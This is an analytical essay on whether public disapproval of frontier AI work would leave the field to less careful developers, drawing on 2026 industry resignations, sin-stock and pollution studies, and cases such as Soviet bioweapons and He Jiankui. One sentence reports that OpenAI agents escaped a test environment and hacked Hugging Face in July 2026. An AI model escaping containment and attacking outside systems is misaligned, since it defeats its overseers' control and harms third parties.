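In an experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, trades earned participants money but cancelled donations for measles vaccines. Of 1,022 participants, 841 rated it socially inappropriate to take €1 for oneself when the alternative was a €1.50 donation. The experiment varied how much each person could trade. When everyone could trade a single unit, 16% tried to make trades that brought them almost nothing and did comparatively large harm. The share was 32% when they could trade three units each in a market scaled up to match, and 83% when any one person could serve the entire market, so that a refusal changed nothing. The amount of trade in that last market was indistinguishable from what completely selfish people would have produced, yet its participants rated such trades about as inappropriate as participants in the other markets did.

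The replacement argument or market selection could explain the collapse. In market selection, the least moral traders take every deal that scrupulous traders refuse, and so determine how much trade there is. This is close to the objection that a few shameless AI developers would carry on after the decent ones had left.

The evidence favours the replacement argument. The great majority of participants traded, including those with ordinary scruples. Ziegler and colleagues also formed groups whose members all had moral preferences near the median, and told them so. These groups had hardly any shameless traders to replace anyone who abstained, yet moral restraint broke down just as completely. When the experimenters led participants to expect more trading by others, they traded more themselves.

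The two sets of results seem to conflict, since a norm restrained people in one but not in the other. They can both be true if a norm works only if people think the act is wrong and expect others to refrain from it. In the open market, participants thought the trades were wrong but expected others to make them anyway. Bartling and Özdemir may have studied a norm that people expected others to keep, or one against a more obvious wrong. This explanation is a guess, although it fits the finding that people traded more when they expected others to.

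In the Zurich experiments, scrupulous participants declined to apply in 38% of rounds when their refusal could reduce the harm, but in only 21% when a simulated worker would replace them. The tasks differed in other ways, so the comparison is loose. But many scrupulous participants seem to have accepted the replacement argument and stayed in the market, though not all did.

AI companies' position is much like the open market. If one company withdrew its best model, its customers could move to a rival, and every company can watch the others release new systems. Frontier development also breaks no norm that most frontier developers accept. Both sets of findings therefore imply that the replacement argument should strongly influence developers now, and the companies do use a version of it to explain why they stay at the frontier. The findings differ only on what would happen after campaigners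 persuaded people that the work was wrong. Ziegler and colleagues' results suggest that many developers would then agree with the campaigners but keep building, at least until they saw their rivals stopping.

### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of text, images and code. In a thread on X, he accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he was leaving the industry.

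Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, found that the whistleblower left after four months, two months before he would have owned his shares, though he still had equity in OpenAI. Most researchers who had resigned from other companies over safety, particularly from Google, had done so after years of work and had presumably kept their shares.

Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would sooner or later skip steps in its oversight. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reported that he had raised his concerns with his bosses and considered moving to a safety role, but found that "even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race".

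Coxon turned down a job in which he might have reduced the danger, because taking it would have made him part of something he thought wrong. This is the aversion to involvement that Schneider and colleagues found in Zurich. Coxon also considered the consequences. According to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, he accepted that his resignation alone would not slow the race and hoped to add an insider's voice to the warnings. His thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed in Turkish, also attacked the replacement argument. He urged researchers not to tell themselves that it was all happening anyway, and to use the moment to demand different conditions.

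Coxon's account of his two employers gives the first premise some support. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the risks. He thought people at Anthropic understood them well but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. His own first response to his worries was to move from OpenAI to Anthropic in May 2026, partly because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. If enough worried people do the same, they will be concentrated at the most careful company, which would then lose the most staff under a norm that shamed every frontier developer equally.

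But Coxon worked on making Anthropic's models more capable, so his departure slowed the company very slightly and took nobody away from its safety teams. Karnofsky's warning applies much better to people such as the safety researcher who left Anthropic earlier in 2026 to take up poetry. The Greek site Reporter.gr mentioned that case in *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* and described Coxon as one of the first Anthropic employees to leave over safety.

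The Straits Times' *To slow down or not?* placed Coxon's resignation within "a growing exodus of safety-focused scientists" from the leading companies. It also quoted Josh Engels, a research scientist who left Google DeepMind in August 2026 and sees a "terrifying chance" of immense harm from AI within five years. An exodus would confirm the first premise only if careful people were leaving at a higher rate than their colleagues. A series of prominent resignations can't establish that, because researchers who leave out of boredom or for a better offer from a rival don't usually publicize it as widely.

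### Staying and objecting

Most of the people who agreed with Coxon kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct, but did not resign. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company was trying its best but was not clearly on track to solve alignment for superintelligence. Stanciuc saw both men as caught in the same trap, in which everyone believes in the danger but nobody thinks stopping alone would help, because the least worried developers would take over the frontier.

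The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went nearly as far. According to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), he said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, then published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building. Amodei and Hubinger resemble the participants in the open market who thought the trades inappropriate and made them anyway, except that both men believe they are reducing the danger by staying, whereas the traders did not reduce any harm by trading.

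Large numbers of employees had already objected two months earlier in "Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 letter asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* lists some of the senior signatories, including Amodei, his co-founder Jared Kaplan, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. The signatories argued that industry, government and society might need the option of buying time to deal with new risks, and warned that competition makes it hard for any company to do so alone.

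These people gave up very little by signing the letter, since they did not have to leave their jobs and their own bosses had signed. The letter is therefore weak evidence of what they would give up, but good evidence that worry is common among the people doing the work, including those at the top.

By November some staff wanted to go further. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. Both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believed that anyone could release the new models safely. Some insiders thought the problems had a solution, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. People who talk to a reporter anonymously are not a representative sample, so we can't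 tell from the article how widespread that last view was. But it does show that some people who think the work should stop still work at the companies doing it.

One proposal in these debates was for companies to keep their most powerful models internal and never release them. If people disapproved only of releases, companies might do this, and they would then advance the frontier where outsiders could not see it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

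When a careful researcher leaves, the field becomes slightly slower and slightly more reckless. One who stays and objects doesn't change the field's average level of caution, and may slow the company down from within. A campaign that led more researchers to stay and object, like Hubinger, than to leave, like Coxon, would therefore avoid most of the adverse selection that the objection predicts, but it would slow development only if employers listened.

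Whether careful people leave depends partly on the form the disapproval takes. A researcher whose friends and family shun him, as Miller wants, can't end the shunning by arguing with his boss, so he has to leave. If critics instead honoured employees who objected publicly, and saved their contempt for those who ignored the danger, careful people would have less reason to go. But this might also make staying comfortable, since an employee could sign a letter, feel better about the job and go back to training models.

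### What scarce researchers can demand

Employers have some reason to listen, because the best researchers are very hard to replace. In 2025, competition for them drove some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026). A company that pays so much for one person must expect to lose a great deal if that person leaves, so even a threat to resign can change what executives do, and the researcher can repeat it for as long as he stays. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation if they want to keep their top people.

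Scarcity also undermines the replacement argument for these researchers. No company would pay them hundreds of millions of dollars if someone equally good would do the work in their place. An engineer with hundreds of qualified applicants for his job can fairly say that his refusal would change little. The few people at the very top are closer to the traders who could each make only one trade, because without them some of the work would go undone, or at least take longer.

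Curi described several cases in which staff may have used this leverage. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees said they had helped shift the company from resisting regulation to working with state lawmakers, and the company later backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. At Anthropic, researchers complicated the company's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

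It is hard to know how much of this the staff caused. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company's policy positions depended on how quickly its technology was advancing. Other people close to the companies pointed to the political backlash against AI, which would have pushed executives the same way. Nearly all of these changes concerned politics and regulation. Brockman's decision cost a political group $25 million, but cancelling a donation does not slow model training.

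The companies have also made some changes closer to the development work itself. OpenAI told Mills in November that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow for more security. Both statements came from company spokespeople, who did not credit employees' objections. The summer's accidents are at least as likely a cause. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI.

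Coxon's resignation had its clearest effects outside the company. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited it with bringing three US senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to support the same bill. The speaker of New York's city council asked him to testify at a hearing on AI, which executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also due to attend. Within days of the resignation, Amodei called on frontier companies to slow down and proposed putting independent evaluators inside each of them. But Amodei cited the Hugging Face attack in his warning, so the timing alone does not show that Coxon changed his mind. A researcher who leaves can speak freely but loses his say in the company's decisions, and this evidence suggests that a single well-timed resignation can do more to advance regulation than to change how the laboratory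 behaves.

Employers can also push back. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which Curi read as a sign that the company's tolerance of dissent had limits. OpenAI said the employees had broken the trust it needs to keep its systems safe. A company under a norm could also pay more, as the Swiss industries appear to do. This would keep some wavering employees and attract people who mind the disapproval less, but it would leave less money for computing power.

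Bargaining power also depends on how many people would leave together. If careful researchers resign one at a time, the company can replace each one, though slowly and at some expense, and those who remain have fewer allies in the next argument. If most of a pretraining team threatened to leave together, the company might be unable to train its next model on schedule. But if the team took the same jobs at a rival, the rival would gain whatever speed their old employer had lost.

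## Who remained when other fields came under a norm

Tobacco companies, arms makers and oil producers have operated under public disapproval for decades. Economists have studied who kept investing in them, which companies sold their businesses, and how the remaining companies behaved. Their data cover whole industries, including companies that received no news coverage.

### Who still buys shares in "sin"

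In *The price of sin*, Hong and Kacperczyk (2009) studied American alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies. They expected pension funds, universities, religious organisations, banks and insurers to avoid these shares, because outsiders can see what these institutions own and may picket them for it. Individuals can keep their holdings private, while mutual funds and hedge funds look for cheap shares.

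Between 1980 and 2006, institutions held about 23% of the shares in sin companies, against 28% in comparable companies. The shortfall came from other institutions than mutual funds and independent advisers (including hedge funds), which did not hold less than usual. Disapproval sorted investors much as critics of a norm expect it to sort AI developers, but a gap of five percentage points is modest for industries with such bad reputations.

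Their reputations also made it more expensive for the companies to raise money by selling shares. Sin companies' shares traded 15 to 20% below those of similar firms, relative to measures such as the book value of their assets, so they had to issue roughly 18 to 25% more shares to raise the same sum. From 1965 to 2006, investors in sin stocks earned 0.26 to 0.29 percentage points a month more than investors in comparable shares, which Hong and Kacperczyk interpret mainly as a reward for holding shares that others would not. The companies relied more on borrowing, perhaps because the public finds it harder to see who lends to a company than who owns it.

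Economists disagree about how much of that extra return comes from shunning. Tobacco companies faced huge lawsuits until they settled with American states in 1997, and investors want compensation for that risk, but the extra return was still 0.21 points a month without tobacco. Other researchers attribute it to sin companies' high profits and cautious investment. In *Shunned Stocks and Market States*, Han, Li and Onishchenko (2021) extended the data to 2018 and found that the extra return had grown since 2009. Most such opportunities shrink once academics publish them and traders act on them. Han and colleagues think this one persisted because many funds' rules forbid buying the shares at any price.

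Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, argue that avoiding a company's shares barely affects the company. When a conscientious investor sells, somebody else buys, and the company has as much cash as before. The sale hurts the company only if the share price falls far enough to make raising money more expensive. The size of that effect depends on how much money investors withhold from the targeted companies, how many companies they avoid, and how closely those companies' shares move with the rest of the market.

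Socially conscious investors hold less than 2% of American stock market wealth and avoid about a quarter of companies. Other investors regard the avoided shares as close substitutes for the rest and readily swap one for the other. Berk and van Binsbergen calculate that this avoidance raises the targeted companies' cost of capital, the return they must offer investors, by 0.0044 percentage points. On $10 billion of new money, that is about $440,000 a year. Socially conscious investors would need to make up more than 80% of the market to have a significant effect. Share prices also hardly moved when companies joined or left the index that the largest social index fund follows.

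The two estimates differ by a factor of several hundred, partly because they measure different things. Hong and Kacperczyk measured the full extra return on a few long-despised industries, including any compensation for the risk of lawsuits, while Berk and van Binsbergen estimated only the effect of today's conscientious investors selling their shares. Under both estimates, the shunned industries stay in business. A frontier AI developer that has to keep raising money to buy chips would be more exposed than a cigarette maker, which can fund itself from sales, but only if most large investors shunned the developer.

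Investors who sell their shares also give up their votes. Berk and van Binsbergen point out that people who sell for moral reasons probably care more about the company's conduct than the people who buy from them, so the remaining shareholders are less likely to push for reform. They recommend buying shares in such companies and using the votes, which is similar to the choice made by AI researchers who stay and object.

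### What polluters do when money costs more

Adverse selection concerns who remains in a field, but stigma might also make the remaining companies behave worse. Hartzmark and Shue (2024), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, tested this with data on companies' greenhouse gas emissions from 2002 to 2020. They call the fifth of companies with the highest emissions per dollar of revenue "brown" and the fifth with the lowest "green". Brown companies emitted 261 times as much per dollar as green ones, so the effect on total emissions depends almost entirely on how brown companies react.

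Their explanation starts from the timing of profits. A cleaner factory costs money now and pays off over many years, while an old, dirty one brings in cash at once. Suppose that a project earns *C* next year, that its earnings then grow at a rate *g* for ever, and that the company's cost of capital is *r*. The project is worth

*C* / (*r* − *g*)

Suppose a dirty project earns $8 million every year, while a clean one earns $4 million next year and 4% more each year after that. At a cost of capital of 8%, each is worth $100 million. If investors demand 9%, the dirty project is worth about $89 million and the clean one $80 million. A company that was undecided between them will now choose the dirty one.

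The data fit this account. When a brown company's cost of capital rose by one percentage point, its emissions rose over the following year by 6.2 tons per million dollars of revenue. When a brown company fell into financial distress, its emissions rose by about 40 to 75 tons per million dollars. Green companies' emissions hardly changed. Bad management could cause both financial trouble and pollution, so Hartzmark and Shue also looked at shocks to the rest of a company's industry, and found much the same pattern. The effects of poor financial returns were larger after five years than after one.

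These increases are small next to the average of 1,308 tons per million dollars of revenue that brown companies already emit. A one-point rise in the cost of capital added about 0.5%, and distress added 3 to 6%. The increases are also measured per dollar of revenue, so if distress makes a company 3 to 6% dirtier but shrinks its revenue by more than about 3 to 5%, its total emissions fall. Hartzmark and Shue agree that a large enough rise in the cost of capital will shrink a dirty company and eventually put it out of business, and they do not claim that avoiding such companies does harm overall. They also take no position on whether investors have raised polluters' costs yet, which Berk and van Binsbergen doubt.

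Safety work at an AI company resembles the clean factory, since it takes money and computing power now, and much of its benefit to the company comes later. A developer short of money would be tempted to cut it. This evidence suggests that a norm could make reckless developers somewhat more reckless by making it more expensive for them to raise money, whereas the objection usually assumes they would carry on as before. In the models of AI races, having fewer rivals mostly makes developers less reckless. The polluters' figures can't establish which effect would be stronger in AI, but making each system a few per cent more dangerous would not outweigh a large fall in the number of systems.

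Hartzmark and Shue also found that conscientious investors gave polluters little reason to improve. Funds that market themselves as sustainable bought more shares in green and middling companies that cut their emissions by a given percentage, but not in brown companies that made the same cut. They held unusually few shares even in the cleanest fifth of companies within dirty industries. An AI company likewise could not escape Miller's stigma by becoming more careful.

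### Which companies sell up

Durand and Vergne (2015), in *Asset divestment as a response to media attacks in stigmatized industries*, found that arms makers were more likely to sell off arms businesses after the media attacked them. Attacks on other arms companies also made a sale more likely, but attacks on the company itself had the most effect. Durand and Vergne explain that companies in a disreputable industry do not like to draw attention to their place in it. A company in a respectable industry might answer its critics in public, but an arms maker can make itself less of a target by quietly selling some of its arms businesses.

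This supports Miller's expectation that a large corporation would worry about being tainted by a small AI laboratory it owned. But an arms factory usually keeps working after its owner sells it, so the media attacks may have changed who made the weapons without reducing how many were made.

American electricity companies faced a similar choice when the public was hostile to nuclear power. They could abandon nuclear projects, scale them back or try to defend their reputations. *Categorical Stigma and Firm Disengagement* examines what they did between 1970 and 2000. According to Bocconi University's summary of the study, the companies most active in nuclear power were the least likely to pull out, even though they were the most likely to be stigmatized. Their identity as nuclear companies seems to have mattered more to them than the public's disapproval.

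In this case, the companies least committed to the industry left first, and they were not necessarily the most careful. A company that runs several reactors may well run them better than one with a minor stake in a single plant, in which case the average standard of operation would improve as the less committed companies left. If AI followed the same pattern, Google and Meta, which have large businesses besides frontier AI, would be more likely to withdraw than OpenAI and Anthropic, which exist to build it. Whether that left the field more reckless would depend on how careful each of the four companies is, and the pattern is no reason to expect the most cautious to leave first.

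### Who buys the oil fields

A company under pressure over its emissions can sell an oil field and report lower emissions the next year, even though the buyer keeps pumping. *Transferred Emissions*, a study by Malek, Baxter and colleagues for the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, analysed sales of oil and gas fields around the world from 2017 to 2021. Private companies usually disclose less than companies listed on the stock market, and 886 deals moved fields from listed companies to private ones, compared with 541 in the other direction.

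Oil and gas fields also moved towards owners that had promised less on climate. Companies with climate commitments sold to companies without them in 10% of deals in 2018 and 15% in 2021. According to the Environmental Defense Fund, 298 deals worth $144.9 billion moved fields from companies that had promised to limit flaring, the burning of unwanted gas, to companies that had not. By another count, 211 deals worth $115.6 billion moved fields from companies with methane targets to companies without them. The two groups may overlap, so adding the totals could count some deals twice.

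Malek and colleagues also followed individual fields after their sale. Apache sold one group of assets to Slant Operating, Oasis Petroleum sold another to Percussion Petroleum, and Shell, TotalEnergies and Eni sold a Nigerian business to Trans-Niger Oil & Gas. Flaring increased after the sale in some of these cases. This is the industry evidence closest to the objection's prediction, because the same field polluted more under an owner with weaker promises.

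However, Malek and colleagues chose deals they considered high-risk, so the cases do not show what happens after a typical sale. They also applied companies' commitments as of early 2022 to deals made up to five years earlier, so some of the "committed" sellers had promised nothing when they sold. In discussing the wider trend, the Environmental Defense Fund openly assumes that companies without targets run their fields less responsibly. That is plausible, but companies with published targets do not necessarily operate more cleanly.

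Disapproval may not have caused many of the sales either. Oil companies sell fields to repay debt, fund dividends or concentrate on their best regions. Occidental Petroleum, for example, sold $9.2 billion of assets in 2021 while paying down its debts. Shell, however, has called such sales a key part of its effort to reach net zero emissions. *Deals Shifting Oil, Gas Fields Away from Climate Committed Firms* (Nasralla, 2022) describes how a sale can improve the seller's climate record on paper but harm the climate overall.

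A laboratory that left frontier AI could do the same damage if it sold its chips, data and trained models to a less careful rival. Malek and colleagues want oil companies to write environmental standards into their contracts of sale, and a departing laboratory could similarly attach safety conditions. It could also delete its most capable models, whereas an oil company cannot delete an oil field. Its researchers would be free to choose their next employer, so where individual workers went would matter here too.

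### The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons

Stigmatized companies usually still obey the law. Some of the best-known cases of defiance involve people or governments that did what nearly everyone else had agreed not to do at all.

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969. Three years later it joined Britain and the Soviet Union in signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons but does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union then enlarged its own programme. Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and biotechnology enterprise. Ken Alibek, its former deputy director, moved to the United States in 1992 and estimated that the whole programme had employed about 60,000 people at its peak. They worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.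 By Alibek's account, one plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax a year in wartime.

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Alibek later said that workers had removed a clogged air filter and that the next shift had started the machinery without a replacement. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. Boris Yeltsin, who was the region's Communist Party chief at the time of the leak, admitted the military's responsibility in 1992. Soon afterwards, Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, led a team that visited the city and mapped where the victims had been on the day of the release. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and livestock had died in villages up to 50 kilometres away.

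The programme kept expanding through the 1980s despite the accident. Western governments had suspected the Soviet Union of cheating but did not grasp the scale of it until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after the United States gave up its own, but this may not show that a norm leaves the field to the less scrupulous. The Soviet programme began long before the convention and might have expanded anyway. Some Soviet officials also believed the American renunciation was a trick, so they may have thought they were still in a race. The work was dangerous even where it was legal and relatively well run. Three people at Fort Detrick, the main American laboratory, died of infections from their work before the American programme ended.

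Secrecy made the Soviet programme more dangerous to the public. Doctors in Sverdlovsk had to treat inhaled anthrax without knowing where it had come from, and no outside body could investigate the laboratory. A state that had admitted to the programme could have warned people downwind. A norm that drove frontier AI into secret government projects would create the same problem, even if the people running those projects were no more reckless than today's developers.

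### The clones that nobody verified

Ian Wilmut and his colleagues in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, and announced her birth in 1997. She was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. Many cloned animals died before or soon after birth, and most scientists concluded that trying to clone a human child would be indefensible. In 2002 the American National Academy of Sciences recommended a legal ban, and many countries passed one.

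A few people announced that they would go ahead anyway. Severino Antinori, an Italian fertility doctor, claimed in 2002 that a patient was pregnant with a clone. On 27 December that year Brigitte Boisselier, a chemist who ran the company Clonaid, announced the birth of a cloned girl named Eve. Clonaid belonged to the Raëlians, a religious movement whose members believe that extraterrestrials created humanity. Boisselier promised independent DNA tests, and Michael Guillen, a former television science editor, agreed to arrange them. He gave up within two weeks because nobody would let his experts near the family, and said the claimed birth might be a hoax. In January 2004 Panayiotis Zavos, an American fertility specialist, said that he had transferred a cloned embryo to a woman's womb, but he soon reported that she was not pregnant.

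None of them produced a child whom independent scientists could test. The norm seems to have left human cloning to some of the least careful people who could have attempted it, as the objection implies. Because they made no progress, their carelessness did little harm. In the worked example, this corresponds to a steep rise in *r* and a fall in *p* almost to zero.

The norm was not the only obstacle to human cloning. Cloning primates is very hard, and scientists at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Shanghai did not report the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method until 2018. Even with a well-funded institute and years of legitimate practice, they obtained only two healthy babies after implanting embryos in more than 60 surrogate mothers. Antinori and Zavos might have failed even if everyone had approved. But disapproval made their task harder, because the embryologists most likely to solve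 the problem did not want to work on it. Miller cites human cloning as a success for moral revulsion, and the case supports him as long as technical difficulty is also counted as a cause.

### He Jiankui's edited embryos

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos whose DNA he had altered. He had used CRISPR, a cheap and widely available method of cutting DNA at a chosen point, to disable a gene called *CCR5*, which HIV uses to enter cells. Editing embryos in the laboratory was already accepted research in several countries, but there was a broad consensus that nobody should yet start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

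His safeguards were poor. The girls' father had HIV, but fertility clinics could already reliably stop a father from passing on the virus by washing his sperm, so the girls did not need the treatment. The consent form described the experiment as an AIDS vaccine project. Chinese investigators found that he had forged the ethical approval and had other people take blood tests in place of the volunteers. Neither girl received the well-studied natural mutation that protects some people from HIV. One kept a working copy of the gene, so she probably gained little protection. He had tested only a few cells from each embryo and could not rule out unintended changes in the rest.

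Other scientists condemned him almost at once. More than 100 Chinese researchers signed a statement calling the experiment "crazy", and the organisers of the Hong Kong conference where he presented it called it irresponsible. His university dismissed him in January 2019. That December, a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and fined him 3 million yuan, then about $430,000. It also convicted two colleagues and disclosed that a third edited baby had been born. China later made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime.

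The condemnation came after the births, although several American scientists had known of his plans. Some had urged him not to go ahead, but none raised a public alarm. He apparently expected admiration, since he hired a publicist and prepared videos for the announcement. The norm ended his career but did not stop him from going ahead, partly because the people who disapproved did so privately.

### Why some got further than others

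The Soviet programme, the would-be cloners and He Jiankui differed in money, in secrecy and in how much they needed other scientists.

| | Soviet programme | Cloning groups | He Jiankui |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | A superpower's budget and about 60,000 staff | Private clinics and a small religious movement | A university post, business connections and a small team |
| Secrecy | Hid its scale for well over a decade | Sought publicity but withheld the evidence | Hid the work until after the births |
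| Need for the wider profession | Low, because the state trained and employed its own scientists | High, for skilled embryologists and independent testing | Moderate, for published methods, clinic staff and recognition |
| Result | Large-scale production and a fatal leak | No verified birth | Three children, then prison |

All three cut corners on safety or evidence, but how far they could go seems to have depended on their backing. The Soviet state could pay scientists, build factories and silence witnesses, so foreign biologists' disapproval had little effect on it. The cloners had no such backing and could not get even a friendly journalist to confirm their story. He Jiankui could manage with a small team because others had already done and published the hard research.

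The difficulty of the task also mattered. Editing a gene in an embryo is much easier than cloning a person, so Clonaid would probably have failed even with He's budget. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of money from the effect of difficulty, but they do show that a willingness to ignore disapproval was not enough. The objection therefore needs its second premise, that the developers who stayed could still advance the frontier. A reckless AI developer with billions of dollars and a government's support would resemble Biopreparat more than Clonaid.

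Famous cases are a biased sample, however. The public remembers the handful of embryologists, out of thousands, who made announcements, but someone who considered cloning a child in 2002 and decided that it would ruin her career left no record. Counting only the people who defied a norm therefore makes it look weaker than it was. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, is a rare partial exception to this lack of records. He said publicly in 2019 that he wanted to implant edited embryos but would ask for official approval first, and the Russian health ministry called the idea premature.

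Famous cases may also make norm-breakers look more careless than they are. Sverdlovsk became notorious because the laboratory leaked, and He Jiankui became notorious because he boasted. A group that broke a norm carefully, kept quiet and had no accidents might go unnoticed. The studies of companies avoid most of this bias because they include companies that behaved unremarkably. They found much milder effects, such as a five-point gap in share ownership and an increase of a few per cent in pollution per dollar.

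## Whether the developers who remain could advance the frontier

Micah Zoltu expects a moderate stigma to change who builds AI without stopping the work. In an online exchange with Geoffrey Miller, he compared AI with pornography, an industry that many people look down on but that makes a lot of money and employs plenty of talented people. He thought AI would make far more money. In his view, disapproval would seriously hinder AI only if it were nearly universal and as strong as people's revulsion at incest. Anything weaker would leave the decisions to people "who are OK working in the dark".

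Miller replied that almost anybody can afford to make porn. A producer needs a couple of performers, a crew of two or three, a few thousand dollars' worth of equipment and somewhere to film for a day. An AI developer needs skilled programmers, cloud computing, long-term premises and tens of millions of dollars, and the people who supply any of these might refuse. Miller did not expect terrorists or radical activists to make much progress without the support of a large institution.

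Zoltu then pointed to PornHub, which he believed had about 150 employees and $100 billion a year in revenue. He thought a company of that size was big enough to build AGI. The revenue figure came from an AI search tool and is almost certainly wrong, since it implies more than $600 million per employee. Miller added that PornHub makes almost no films itself and mainly advertises the work of small producers, who earn money from subscriptions.

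Miller was right that AI is expensive, but his figure now looks far too low. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, frontier companies will soon have data centres that each cost tens of billions of dollars and contain millions of chips. That is about a thousand times what Miller had in mind. Advancing the frontier also requires building something better than every existing system, whereas a pornographer can make a living from mediocre films.

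High costs rule out small outfits, but they alone don't prove Miller right, because the companies that can pay them are among the richest in the world and could withstand many refusals. PornHub is still in business after Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on the site in December 2020. They did so after a New York Times column reported that it carried videos of child abuse, and PornHub removed millions of videos from unverified users within days. The card companies objected to illegal videos, not to pornography in general. Suppliers can apparently force a company to behave better, but persuading them to shut down a whole industry would be much harder.

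Another commenter suggested cybercrime as a comparison. It takes more skill than porn and carries a worse stigma, but it flourishes where governments tolerate or support it. Cybercrime is probably the closer comparison for AI developers in countries whose governments want them to succeed.

### Chips, money and people

Epoch AI considers computing power the most important factor in who can compete at the frontier. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, counting what Chinese companies rent abroad as Chinese. Based on how AI has improved with computing power in the past, the Institute estimates that this advantage alone should put the Americans about 13 months ahead.

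Sixteen is four doublings, so on these figures each halving of a company's computing power would set it back by only about three months. This rough arithmetic suggests that disapproval would have to deprive a company of most of its chips to delay it for long.

Disapproval alone is unlikely to restrict the supply of chips to the developers who remain. The American cloud companies that own many of the largest data centres also build frontier models or hold shares in companies that do, so campaigners would have to persuade Google, for example, to stop supplying its own AI developers. Only law is likely to restrict the supply, and it does so imperfectly. Despite American export controls on advanced chips, Chinese companies still get some by smuggling them or renting them through foreign clouds.

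Investors might be easier to shame, but many of them do not choose which shares they buy. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Eleven days later, they rose about 7% on the morning that the company's delay to its next model made headlines. MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares regardless of what their managers thought of AI. OpenAI and Anthropic still have to raise money. But Google and Meta, like the cigarette makers, can pay for much of their work from their own profits, so only a law or a customer boycott would have much effect on them.

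Disapproval is most likely to influence researchers, since they can leave without anyone's permission, but it is unclear how many would have to leave to keep the remaining developers from advancing the frontier. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that at the end of 2025 DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff. DeepSeek had nonetheless stayed within months of the frontier, although it is easier for a small team to follow others than to lead.

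A norm confined to America might also lead some researchers to move abroad. Researchers of Chinese origin made up more than a third of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025. Of 100 such researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Qian thinks Chinese companies struggle to attract them because they pay far less and have fewer chips for experiments. But Qian was describing researchers whose work in America was well paid and admired. More of them would presumably go back if their American friends shunned them and people in China did not.

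Researchers' refusals will also matter less as AI systems do more of the research. In April 2026, Epoch AI described the resulting gains as perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing. By September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thought AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer. A developer that can replace researchers with computing power depends more on chips and less on people, who may care about disapproval.

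### Large companies that ignore the norm

If the norm led Anthropic to give up frontier work while OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI carried on, those four would keep their chips, their money and most of their staff, and some would be only months from the point where Anthropic had stopped. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of tests into one score, Google DeepMind's models have ranged from slightly ahead of the frontier trend to about seven months behind it, and xAI's from one month behind to nearly a year. Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had probably lost a good part of "a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model from February to June, according to Tech Trenches.

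If OpenAI left as well, the others would have further to go to reach the frontier. Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, thought in September that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier and that their rivals would find it hard to catch up. But even rivals that couldn't catch up while the two companies kept advancing might overtake them if they stopped.

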